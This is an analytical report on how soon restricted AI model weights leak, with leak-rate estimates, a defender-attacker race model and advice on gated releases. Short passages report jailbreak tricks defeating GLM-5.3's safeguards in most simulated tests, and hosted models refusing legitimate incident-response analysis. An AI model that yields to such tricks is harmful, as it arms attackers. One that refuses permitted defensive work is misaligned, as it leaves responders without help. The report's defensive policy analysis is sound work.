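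| GPT-2, largest version | About 6 months, ended by OpenAI | 4 organisations by August 2019 | 1.5 billion | About 6 GB | Shared for research | Unknown |
| AlphaFold 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weights for noncommercial use only | Unknown |

Only the rows for Stable Diffusion and OPT-175B are complete. Their recipient counts are hard to compare because Stable Diffusion's recipients are people, while most of OPT-175B's are probably institutions.

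### Recipients

Restricted releases of different lengths can be compared in recipient-days, the number of recipients multiplied by the number of days they had access before a leak. About a thousand researchers had access to Stable Diffusion for 7 to 12 days before it leaked, according to the dates above and the head count in ETCentric, which gives one leak in about 7,000 to 12,000 recipient-days.

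Meta had approved 668 entities for OPT-175B by 26 July 2022. If no public copy existed before 2023, those entities went 158 days without a leak, which is 105,544 recipient-days. The true total may be higher, because many of them had access before 26 July and Meta may have approved others later.

At Stable Diffusion's rate, one would expect 9 to 15 leaks of OPT-175B in that time. If that rate were exactly right and recipients acted independently, the chance of no leaks would be at most about 1 in 6,600.

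But the rate comes from a single leak, which could have come early by luck. If the recipients of both models were equally likely to leak on any given day, the chance that the one leak would be of Stable Diffusion would be 6 to 10%, because Stable Diffusion accounts for that share of the combined recipient-days. That chance is too high to conclude that Stable Diffusion's recipients were more likely to leak.

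The answer also depends on the dates and on what counts as a recipient. The quarter and the five people in this table are illustrative guesses.

| Assumption about OPT-175B | Recipient-days without a leak | Leaks expected at Stable Diffusion's rate | Chance of the leak falling on Stable Diffusion, at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 668 entities, to the end of 2022 | 105,544 | 9 to 15 | 6 to 10% |
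| 668 entities, to 15 February 2023 | 136,272 | 11 to 19 | 5 to 8% |
| Only a quarter of them downloaded it, to the end of 2022 | 26,386 | 2 to 4 | 21 to 31% |
| Five people at each had the file, to the end of 2022 | 527,720 | 44 to 75 | 1 to 2% |

There is some support for the third row. *GPT-Free* quotes Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence as saying that he would love to use OPT-175B but that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure to run this model." Some approved applicants may never have downloaded the weights, in which case they couldn't have leaked them. Some researchers given access to Stable Diffusion may not have downloaded its weights either, but they had less reason not to, since the model ran on a gaming graphics card.

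If OPT-175B's public copy appeared in mid-April 2023, which is only a guess, the model leaked once in about 176,000 recipient-days. That rate would be 15 to 25 times lower than Stable Diffusion's.

Another problem is that Stable Diffusion is in this comparison because it leaked. If ten models each had a thousand recipients and the low leak rate obtained by pooling Stable Diffusion with OPT-175B's months without a leak, the chance that at least one would leak would be 46% within a week and 64% within 12 days. Reporters would write about the one that leaked, and its recipients would seem unusually careless even though all ten models had the same leak rate.

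GPT-2 and Miqu had far fewer recipients, but Miqu leaked and GPT-2 did not. Four organisations held GPT-2 for six months, or roughly 720 recipient-days. At Stable Diffusion's leak rate, the expected number of leaks over that time is at most about 0.1. With so few recipients, OpenAI's partners could have been as careless as Stable Diffusion's researchers and still have had a good chance of avoiding a leak.

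Miqu leaked even though it had few recipients. Mistral said only that "a few" customers had the model. If there were five and each held it for the full four months, that is one leak in 615 recipient-days, at least 11 times Stable Diffusion's rate. But these recipients are companies, and if twenty people at each could copy the file, the total rises to 12,300 person-days and Miqu's rate becomes about the same as Stable Diffusion's.

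The number of recipients probably matters, as the formula for the chance of a leak implies, but the leak rate per recipient seems to differ so much between models that the number alone predicts little. For example, OPT-175B had 668 recipients and Miqu only a handful, yet Miqu leaked first.

### Size

Large models are hard to run. They are also slow to download, but this hardly matters because anyone who wants a model badly enough will leave a computer on overnight. The LLaMA torrent ran at about 11 megabytes a second on 4 March 2023, according to shawwn. At that speed, Stable Diffusion takes six minutes to download, OPT-175B nine hours and Llama 3.1 405B most of a day.

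The hardware needed to run the model is a better candidate. Both of Stability AI's models ran on consumer graphics cards. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model's 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single V100 chip. Hobbyists then reduced the hardware requirements. By 5 March, two days after the leak, a user called MacsHeadroom had compressed the largest version to eight bits per weight and was running it on one rented A100 chip for $1.50 an hour. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that the programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook Pro.

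OPT-175B was much harder to run. Sheng, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *FlexGen*, calculated that a model of its size needs at least five A100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and complicated methods for dividing the work between them. At MacsHeadroom's price, five chips would have cost $7.50 an hour. That is affordable for an evening, so expertise may have been as much of an obstacle as money.

The FlexGen program removed the need for several chips, but it still required a lot of memory, disk space and time. Besides its one graphics chip, the test machine had 208 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 1.5 terabytes of disk. To reach its top speed without compression, FlexGen processed 256 requests together and took three hours and twenty minutes to return answers of 32 tokens each. That was acceptable for a researcher scoring a model on a benchmark, but too slow for someone who wanted to chat with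 it.

The hardware explanation fits the cases so far well. Three models that people could run at home, at least in their smaller versions, leaked within two weeks, and one that they couldn't run at home took at least nine months to leak. GPT-2 is small and didn't leak, but the small number of recipients is enough to explain that.

Llama 3.1 405B leaked before Meta released it, even though it needed more than twice as much memory as OPT-175B. Compression reduced the memory needed, but NVIDIA still described fitting a version with four bits per weight on two of its H200 chips, which are made for data centres. If the leak came from a repository that somebody forgot to make private, the hardware requirements were irrelevant, because accidental exposure doesn't depend on demand for the model. People then spread the files although few could use them, perhaps for the satisfaction of being first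 to post a famous model.

A need for expensive hardware therefore seems to lower the chance that a recipient posts the weights on purpose, but not the chance of an accidental release. This deterrent also weakens over time, so a developer can't assume that a model too big for hobbyists now will stay too big. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, found that the average downloaded model was 17 times as large in 2025 as in 2020, and that the use of quantisation, the compression that made Miqu smaller, had risen fivefold.

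### Commercial value

The owner of a valuable model has more reason to choose recipients carefully, write strict contracts and hunt for whoever leaks it, but outsiders also have more reason to want it. The owner's precautions tend to lengthen containment and outside demand tends to shorten it. The known cases can't show which effect is stronger, partly because some owners of valuable models never hand out the weights.

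Bloomberg, the financial data company, chose not to release a language model it had trained for finance. *BloombergGPT*, published in March 2023, the month LLaMA leaked, notes that selective access for researchers "isn't a guarantee that the model cannot be leaked." Bloomberg was worried about its training data as well as the model. People can extract long passages of training text from a model's weights, so a leak could expose the company's collection of financial documents. The model has no containment time because nobody outside the company ever received it. If owners generally act this way, the models shared under restricted access are the ones whose owners could tolerate a leak.

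Miqu is the only model in the table that a company had supplied to business customers, and it shows that a model can stay valuable to outsiders after it becomes less valuable to its owner. Mistral had already moved on from Miqu, but in some users' tests it beat even Mistral Medium, then the company's strongest model, according to The Decoder. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* speculated that a free GPT-4-class model would put pressure on OpenAI's subscription business. Such a model is a likely candidate for a leak because its owner guards it less closely while outsiders still want it.

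Commercial value is less clearly a reason to post weights publicly. Anyone can download a file from 4chan for free, so a recipient who wanted money would do better to sell the weights privately. High commercial value could therefore lead to more private sales and fewer public leaks.

Stable Diffusion, LLaMA, SDXL 0.9 and OPT-175B all went to recipients under licences that limited them to research or other noncommercial use, yet their containment times range from about a week to at least nine months. The licence can't explain that difference, and what the owner stood to lose from a leak doesn't easily explain it either. Stability AI had little to lose from its first leak because it was about to let everyone use the model, including commercially, as Willison noted after the release. But Meta wasn't selling OPT-175B either, and that model stayed contained much longer.

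### Demand

Demand is hard to measure because a leak creates publicity, and publicity creates demand. Measurements taken after a leak can therefore overstate how much people wanted the model beforehand.

Access requests are the most direct measure of demand. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported in July that Meta had received more than 100,000 for the first LLaMA. Applications had been open for 144 days, so the average was about 700 a day. OPT-175B drew more than 4,500 requests in its first 84 days, or about 54 a day. LLaMA's daily average was about 13 times as high, but most of those 144 days came after the leak, when LLaMA was famous, and some applicants may have wanted a legitimate copy of a file they could already get from a torrent. The number of requests in LLaMA's first week would be much more informative than the total, but Meta hasn't published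 it.

There is other evidence of unmet demand for LLaMA before it leaked. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* reported that many people, including industry researchers and well-known enthusiasts, had complained that Meta rejected them for no apparent reason. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) reported that the torrent appeared in a long-running 4chan discussion called "AI Chatbot General". The leaker thus had an audience already looking for chatbots to play with.

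This kind of interest depends on people expecting a model to be good, whether or not it is. Just after the leak, Presser wrote that people on Twitter were saying LLaMA's output was much worse than GPT-3's, and that hardly anyone had been able to try the largest version. People were downloading LLaMA because of Meta's published scores.

Before Stable Diffusion leaked, testers of the hosted version were generating an average of about 170 images each per day, based on Stability AI's daily image count. This shows only that demand was high, because no language model in the table has a comparable figure and an image isn't equivalent to an access request.

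The measures of demand for OPT-175B taken after its leak agree with the one taken before it. The public copy from Neko-Institute-of-Science has six likes, which is very few for a model of GPT-3's size, although likes are a crude measure because most people who download a model never click the like button. Community tools also suggest that demand was low. Users had LLaMA running on cheaper hardware within days of its leak, whereas FlexGen, which did the same for OPT-175B, came from university and industry researchers and appeared nine months after the model became available on request.

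#### What the download logs offer

Hugging Face's records look like a better source. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses weekly download counts from June 2020 to August 2025, which covers every leak in the table. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, so a single machine can't inflate the total.

The logs, though, lack some of the data needed to answer this question. They exclude torrent downloads, which is how LLaMA and SDXL 0.9 spread, and would record the copies of LLaMA on Hugging Face only until the site took them down. According to the version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* submitted for review, the study also drops models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which might well exclude a copy with six likes. The public data may not go back far enough either, since the page for the study's released dataset describes a weekly history that starts in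 February 2025, after all of these leaks.

Even a complete count of downloads could misrepresent demand. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads the smallest OPT model whenever its developers test their code, which might make OPT seem more in demand than it is. A model's age and size also distort the totals, and Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes a score that adjusts downloads for both.

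The logs might be more useful for measuring exposure than demand. Stability AI gave researchers the Stable Diffusion weights through Hugging Face, so the site's internal records could show how many researchers downloaded the files before the leak, and when the first one did. The upload date of the public copy of OPT-175B is uncertain by months, and finding the first week with any downloads would narrow it.

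### LLaMA against OPT-175B

These two models come closest to a controlled comparison. Meta built both, released both under noncommercial licences, invited the same kinds of applicant, reviewed the applications and sent download links to the people it approved. One leaked in a week and the other took at least nine months. Quite a lot else differed between them, though, so we can learn less from the comparison than we otherwise could.

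| | OPT-175B | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Gate opened | 3 May 2022 | 24 February 2023 |
| Versions behind the gate | Only the largest | All four |
| Quality, by Meta's tests | Roughly equal to GPT-3 | 13-billion version better than GPT-3 on most benchmarks |
| Hardware for the smallest gated version | At least five A100 chips | One ordinary graphics chip with enough memory |
| Requests per day | About 54, before any known leak | About 700, mostly after the leak |
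| Recipients | 668 entities after 12 weeks | Unknown |

One obvious difference between OPT and LLaMA is quality. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, set out to match GPT-3 and roughly did so on ten tasks, but fell short on three. Anyone who only wanted to use such a model could already pay OpenAI for GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues aimed higher, and LLaMA's largest version answered 39.9% of questions correctly on a factual test, compared with 29.9% for GPT-3, when each was given 64 worked examples. They also wrote that OPT and the other open models of the time couldn't compete with the best closed ones.

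The availability of smaller versions may matter more. Zhang and colleagues gated only the largest OPT model and openly released versions with up to 66 billion weights, so hobbyists had a legal substitute that was easier to run. In February 2023, Willison relayed reports in *FlexGen* of people running the 30-billion-weight version on their own machines. Even the smallest LLaMA model was gated, so people with modest computers, the largest group, had to apply or wait for a leak. If this made the difference, a developer could protect a large model by openly releasing a smaller version.

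The two releases also differ in date. ChatGPT came out between them, in November 2022, and millions of people discovered that they liked talking to language models. Stable Diffusion also leaked in that period, which showed would-be leakers that a leak was possible and that they were unlikely to face serious consequences.

The timing of the OPT-175B leak suggests that the date mattered. OPT-175B had been restricted for nine months or more and LLaMA for a week, yet they may have become public within weeks of each other. A surge of interest in early 2023 could explain this, but it would be a strange coincidence if the leak rate depended only on how long recipients had held the file. The first leak may instead have prompted the second, since the person who posted OPT-175B was also converting LLaMA files. In either case, outside events seem to have mattered more than how long the weights had been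 restricted.

Demand is the most plausible explanation for the different outcomes of LLaMA and OPT-175B, but it comes from comparing only two models after the fact. Meta may also have approved LLaMA's first applicants faster or less carefully than OPT-175B's, in which case lax screening would explain the leak without any difference in demand.

### Why a regression would mislead

There are too few cases here for a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. A regression could do that with hundreds of gated releases, but here its estimates would look precise and be almost meaningless.

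Only four leaks have dates for both the gated release and the public posting, even counting OPT-175B, which has a wide date range. Estimating the effects of four factors takes five numbers, one for each factor and one for the baseline. With only four leaks, many sets of effects would fit the data perfectly, including some in which having more recipients delays leaks. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have about ten events per factor, which would mean about forty leaks here.

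Testing the factors one at a time doesn't solve the problem. A factor with no influence on timing still has a 1 in 12 chance of ranking four leaks exactly from fastest to slowest or from slowest to fastest. With four such factors, the chance that at least one does so is 29%.

The factors also vary together. OPT-175B was the oldest of the four models and the hardest to run, and it seems to have been the least wanted. Any of these could explain why it leaked last, and no calculation can separate them when they all change in the same case. The empty cells add to the problem because someone would have to fill them with guesses, which would probably reflect what that person already believed about leaks.

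Developers already have records that could fill in more of the table. The row for LLaMA lacks only the number of applicants Meta had approved by 3 March 2023. If Meta had approved 15,000, LLaMA would have leaked after about as many recipient-days as OPT-175B went without a known leak in 2022, and the contrast between the two models would largely disappear. If Meta had approved 500, LLaMA would have leaked after about a thirtieth as many recipient-days.

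## How to forecast a leak and plan a restricted release around it

Four dated leaks are too few to predict when the next model will leak, but they give a rough range of possible times. A developer can check whether its plan would work across most of that range. Gated releases usually have a purpose with a deadline. For example, security teams may need three months to fix the flaws a model can find. The forecast only has to be accurate enough to judge whether the weights will probably stay contained that long.

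### Making the forecast

Suppose a developer plans to give 40 organisations a model that finds security flaws. They will have it for 90 days before the public does, and two named people at each organisation may copy the model's weights.

The forecast starts with the past cases that are most similar in who held the weights and how they got them. Miqu went to business customers, OPT-175B mostly to institutions, and Stable Diffusion to individual researchers, so all three are partly relevant. LLaMA is also relevant, but nobody outside Meta knows how many recipients it had, so we can't use it to calculate a leak rate. Llama 3.1 405B is relevant only to the risk of a leak just before launch.

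The next step is to apply each case's leak rate to the new release, using matching units. Stable Diffusion's rate is per person, so it applies to the 80 people, while the other two rates apply to the 40 organisations.

| Past case | Rough leak rate | Mean time to a leak in the new release |
|---|---|---|
| Miqu | One per 615 recipient-days, if Mistral had five customers | 15 days |
| Stable Diffusion | One per 7,000 to 12,000 recipient-days | 88 to 150 days |
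| OPT-175B | One per 176,000 recipient-days, if it leaked in mid-April 2023 | 12 years |

The range of two weeks to twelve years is wide, but a narrower one would be falsely precise because each rate comes from a single leak. All three models eventually leaked, and including models that never did would probably extend the range beyond twelve years.

The developer then has to judge how likely each part of the range is. It might assign a 25% chance to a mean time to a leak of 14 days, 50% to 300 days and 25% to 12 years. The chance of a leak within the 90 days is nearly 100% in the fast case, 26% in the middle one and 2% in the slow one, which averages to 38% when weighted by those odds. Averaging the leak rates instead would overstate the risk, at 83%.

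Demand for the model and ease of running it come third. There are too few past examples to support a rule such as "double the rate if the model runs on a gaming computer". A developer can instead adjust the probabilities of the three cases and write down why. If hobbyists could run the model at home, and the developer had turned many of them away, it might raise the fast case from one in four to one in two and split the rest evenly between the other two. The chance of a leak would then rise from 38% to 57%. The developer should judge hardware needs as of the end of the restriction, not the start. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier, according to its overview page, *Open-weight models*.

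Fourth, the developer adds the other routes to availability. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. For example, if a leak occurs every 300 days on average and a substitute appears every 384 days, the first of the two arrives after 168 days on average. A planned public release has a date, so the developer enters it in the forecast as a deadline instead of a rate. An accidental early posting by a hosting partner is a one-off risk in the days before launch. LLaMA and perhaps OPT-175B leaked close together in early 2023, which is a reason to doubt the assumption of independence.

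Finally, the developer compares the result with how long the restriction is meant to last. A 38% chance of a leak in 90 days may be tolerable if most of the recipients will have finished their work after a month. If a public leak the day after the first delivery would be a disaster, the developer shouldn't hand over the weights at all, because a leak that early is quite possible.

### Commey's race between defenders and attackers

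Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this last comparison as a race. A developer gives a model to selected defenders and publishes the weights after a fixed time. A defender gets a real head start only by putting protection in place before the public release and before attackers obtain a substitute. Commey's Proposition 5 gives the chance that this happens:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

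- μ is the rate at which a defender deploys protection, so the mean deployment time is 1/μ.
- λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain an adequate substitute.
- τ is the length of the window between the first delivery and the public release.

The fraction is the chance that the defender would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before it does close. To derive the formula, Commey takes each moment in the window, multiplies the chance that the defender finishes at that moment by the chance that the attackers still have nothing, and adds up the results:

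P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt) dt

In one of Commey's examples, defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year. A window of restricted access then succeeds only about 11% of the time, whether it lasts one year or forever, so a long restriction does little for defenders who are slow to use it.

For the invented release, suppose that deployment takes 30 days on average. Commey's baseline for attackers is λ = 0.95 a year, or a mean of 384 days. In daily rates, μ is 0.0333 and λ is 0.0026, so a 90-day window gives

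P = 0.0333/0.0359 × (1 − e^(−0.0359 × 90)) = 0.93 × 0.96 = 89%

The 30 days are an optimistic assumption. Commey's baseline rate for defenders is 2.5 a year, or a mean of 146 days, and at that speed the chance falls to 42%. These rates are all illustrative, and Commey stresses that nobody has measured the real ones.

#### Adding leaks to the model

Commey's formula leaves out leaks by the selected defenders. Including them takes one more rate, k, for the chance per day that any of the recipients leaks the weights:

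P = μ/(μ + λ + k) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ + k)τ))

This extension of Commey's model assumes that attackers can use the weights on the day they leak. The table uses the same 30-day deployment time and λ.

| Mean time to a leak | 30-day window | 90-day window | 180-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 61% | 89% | 93% |
| 300 days | 59% | 82% | 85% |
| 14 days | 30% | 31% | 31% |

Slow leaks do defenders little harm, and a longer window helps. If leaks are fast, extending the window from one month to six raises the chance of success by about one percentage point, because the weights will be public long before the official date. Faster deployment still helps in that case. If the leak comes after 14 days on average, cutting the mean deployment time from 30 days to 7 raises the chance of success from 31% to 66%. A developer that fears a quick leak should put its effort into helping recipients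 deploy rather than negotiating a longer restriction.

If the three leak times have the same odds as before, a typical defender has a 71% chance overall of being protected in time with the 90-day window. Of 40 similar organisations, about 28 on average would be, and 12 would not.

Adding k risks counting leaks twice, because elsewhere in the paper Commey defines λ broadly enough to include theft and leaks as well as rival models and distillation (training a new model on another model's answers). Anyone who adds k should therefore estimate λ without leaks.

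Defenders should also count a fix as deployed only when it reaches users, who may not install it until days or weeks after the software company publishes it. In the meantime, the published fix may give attackers enough to start building an attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

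### How soon substitutes arrive

Open models currently match the best public closed models after two to six months. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal score to when the open model's weights came out. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

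Raschka also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out 29 days earlier. The 64-day figure is more useful for a forecast because it measures how long an open model took to catch up.

The gap seems longer for cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two open models and put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two studies used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

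The measured gap between open and closed models can depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to whether an open model can replace a closed one.

If the mean time until a substitute arrives is six and a half months instead of Commey's 384 days, the 90-day window's chance of success falls only from 89% to 84%. Even that probably overstates the effect, because a constant rate of arrival implies a 37% chance of a substitute within the first 90 days. The cyber gap has lately run from four to seven months, which suggests that a substitute is unlikely to arrive that early but quite likely to arrive by the eighth month. Leaks are therefore the bigger worry for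 short windows, and substitutes for windows of more than about half a year.

A substitute makes containment matter less only if it can do what worried the developer, and it may do only part of that. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports figures from Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed the model, in which GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the closed model Claude Fable 5 at finding security flaws but worse at exploiting them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

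People also have to be able to run the substitute. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, so it is more useful to a criminal group with servers than to a teenager with a laptop. The gaps all concern general-purpose models that the public could already use. A gated model ahead of every public one, or a specialised biological tool, could go unmatched for much longer.

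### Choosing how to restrict the release

A developer can reduce the risk of a leak, or the damage from one, by approving fewer recipients, setting a public release date, adding recipients in stages, or keeping the model on its own servers. Each option has a different drawback for researchers.

| Choice | Research lost | Control gained |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer recipients | Work by everyone left out, often smaller groups | A lower leak rate and a short list of suspects |
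| Short window with a fixed public date | A few weeks' delay for most researchers | A limit on how much time a leak can cost, but no control after the date |
| Recipients added in stages | Delay for those in later stages | A chance to stop before more people have the file |
| Hosted access | Retraining, study of the model's inner workings, private use | Monitoring, withdrawal of access and no file to leak |

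#### Fewer recipients

Giving the weights to fewer recipients helps protect them but leaves more defenders without them. Suppose every recipient is a defender and the leak rate is one per 10,000 recipient-days, which is within the range for Stable Diffusion. With 10 recipients, each has an 87% chance of deploying protection in time, so about 9 succeed. With 100 recipients, the chance falls to 71%, and about 71 succeed. With 1,000, it falls to 25%, and about 245 succeed.

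Adding recipients thus protects more of them in total, but with diminishing returns. At this leak rate, at most 333 defenders can be protected in time, however many the developer approves, because each addition brings the expected leak closer for all the others. Each addition also harms people outside the programme, who face the leaked model sooner and without protection. The best early recipients are therefore those whose work protects many others, such as the maintainers of widely used software.

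#### A fixed public date

A fixed date suits a developer that is willing to publish the model and wants a few weeks to prepare. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). According to Raschka, it met that date. Customers didn't need the weights in the meantime, so they had nothing to leak.

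A developer that shares the weights during the restricted window risks a leak. SDXL 0.9 leaked about halfway through its planned 26-day window. Because a release date was already set, the developer lost only about 13 days of secrecy. A developer that never meant to publish would have lost far more.

The date can also be hard to keep if testing turns up a problem. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. It first released the model only to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that Z.ai said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation before publishing the weights on 28 August. KIberblick noted that an announced date had passed in the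 meantime. A developer should probably state in advance which test results would delay the release, so that a delay doesn't look like a broken promise.

#### Recipients in stages

Staging the release reduces total exposure a little. If 10 of the 40 organisations get the model immediately and the other 30 get it a month later, total exposure over the 90 days is 2,700 recipient-days instead of 3,600.

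The developer also learns from the first stage, but a small one is better for finding practical problems, such as recipients who copy the file to a shared server, than for measuring the leak rate. Even if recipients were as leaky as Miqu's appear to have been, 10 organisations would have a 61% chance of going the first month without a leak. With 40 organisations the chance would be 14%, so a month without a leak would be much stronger evidence of a lower leak rate.

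#### Hosted access

Hosted access is the only option that gives recipients no file to leak. Outsiders can still break in, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview, but the developer can then shut them out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) assigns each type of access a multiplier on expected harm: 1 for a public hosted service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. These values are assumptions, but they help show how a leak suddenly moves gated weights from the safest category to the most dangerous.

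Offering a model only through hosted access rules out research that needs the weights themselves, which AISI notes includes some of its own Model Transparency team's work. Hosted models may also refuse legitimate work. After the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial models refused the staff's request to analyse the attack because the evidence contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house. Commey suggests an emergency mode for approved responders, with a separate workspace and a log of everything they do. That would fix the refusals without releasing the weights, although some responders would still not want to send their evidence to an outside company.

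Finding flaws in software rarely requires a model's weights, so hosted access looks like the best default for the hypothetical release, with the weights reserved for the few recipients who can name a task that needs them.

### Whether a short delay is worth having

The best evidence that a short delay helps comes from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that restricting Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks on its own, became downloadable less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests.

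Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this argument. The number of flaws found also doesn't show how many the defenders fixed in time. Still, defenders who find flaws first can fix them before attackers use them, and it would be surprising if none of those 10,000 mattered. The example is better evidence for a head start in general than for gated weights, because the defenders had only hosted access.

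Others think restriction no longer works. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be limited to well-meaning users. If so, a restricted release mostly stops people who apply honestly and accept a refusal.

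Commey quantifies this objection. Sophisticated attackers can steal weights, copy a hosted model's behaviour or buy access through intermediaries, while a small hospital or a volunteer programmer can do none of these. In Commey's baseline, attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and excluded defenders wait 1.43 years, so the restriction delays defenders over four months longer. These are assumed values, and the result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers.

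The objection also applies only to attackers with resources. Opportunistic criminals usually have no other way to get such a model, so a public release gives them nearly all of its power at once. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and none was best in all of them. Immediate open release with safeguards was best in 44%, a head start for defenders followed by release in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey tried, not probabilities.

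Uren's argument went too far for the summer of 2026, when open models still trailed by several months in cyber capabilities. A delay of that length is worth having if the people given access have specific work to finish and will finish it in time. If a developer can't say what that work is, Uren's argument is mostly right, and restricting the release will hold back careful users without protecting anyone.

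### Signs that the forecast is failing

Slow deployment is the easiest sign to spot. If the mean deployment time is 30 days, half of the recipients should have protection by day 21 and 78% by day 45. If only 40% have it by day 45, the true mean is closer to 88 days. With a leak every 300 days on average, a 90-day window would then have a 52% chance of success instead of 82%. The developer could send engineers to help, or extend the window if it has not promised a date.

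The forecast should also change if 30 days pass without a leak. Under the odds given earlier, the chance of the fast case then falls from 25% to 4%, and the chance of a leak in the remaining 60 days is 16%, compared with 34% for a 60-day period without that information. The lower figure is justified only if the developer has searched for copies.

Other signs point towards an earlier leak:

- More people have the file than the developer approved, or one login downloads it from several places.
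- Requests for access far exceed the number expected, or rejected applicants complain in public.
- Somebody publishes a tool that makes models of this size much cheaper to run, as FlexGen did for OPT-175B.
- Strangers discuss details of the model that only recipients should know, or offer files under its name.

Commey lists four events that should reopen a release decision: new weights from a foreign developer, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users have removed safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protections. The first two can make a restriction pointless even without a leak.

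### What to prepare before the first download

The developer should write down its forecast with a date and a probability, such as "38% chance of a public copy within 90 days". Otherwise it will be tempted to believe it had expected whatever happened. It should also record when it announced the model, opened hosted access and delivered the first file, and when each recipient had protection in place.

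Each recipient should name the people who may copy the file and agree to report a lost laptop or a misconfigured server. The developer should assure recipients that they won't be cut off for reporting. If the developer marks each copy, it should tell the recipients. Someone should check from an outside account that the repository is private.

The developer should also prepare its response to a leak in advance, because the first hours matter most. It should know whom to contact at Hugging Face and GitHub, and have a statement drafted that confirms or denies that the files are genuine, so that people don't have to guess which copies are safe. It should also decide in advance whether to keep its application form after a leak.

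Most importantly, a developer that restricts access to a model to give defenders time should have unfinished fixes, advice for users and a list of the most exposed systems ready to send out on the day of a leak. If the weights leak on day 14, roughly six in ten recipients will still be working on their defences and will need whatever is ready.
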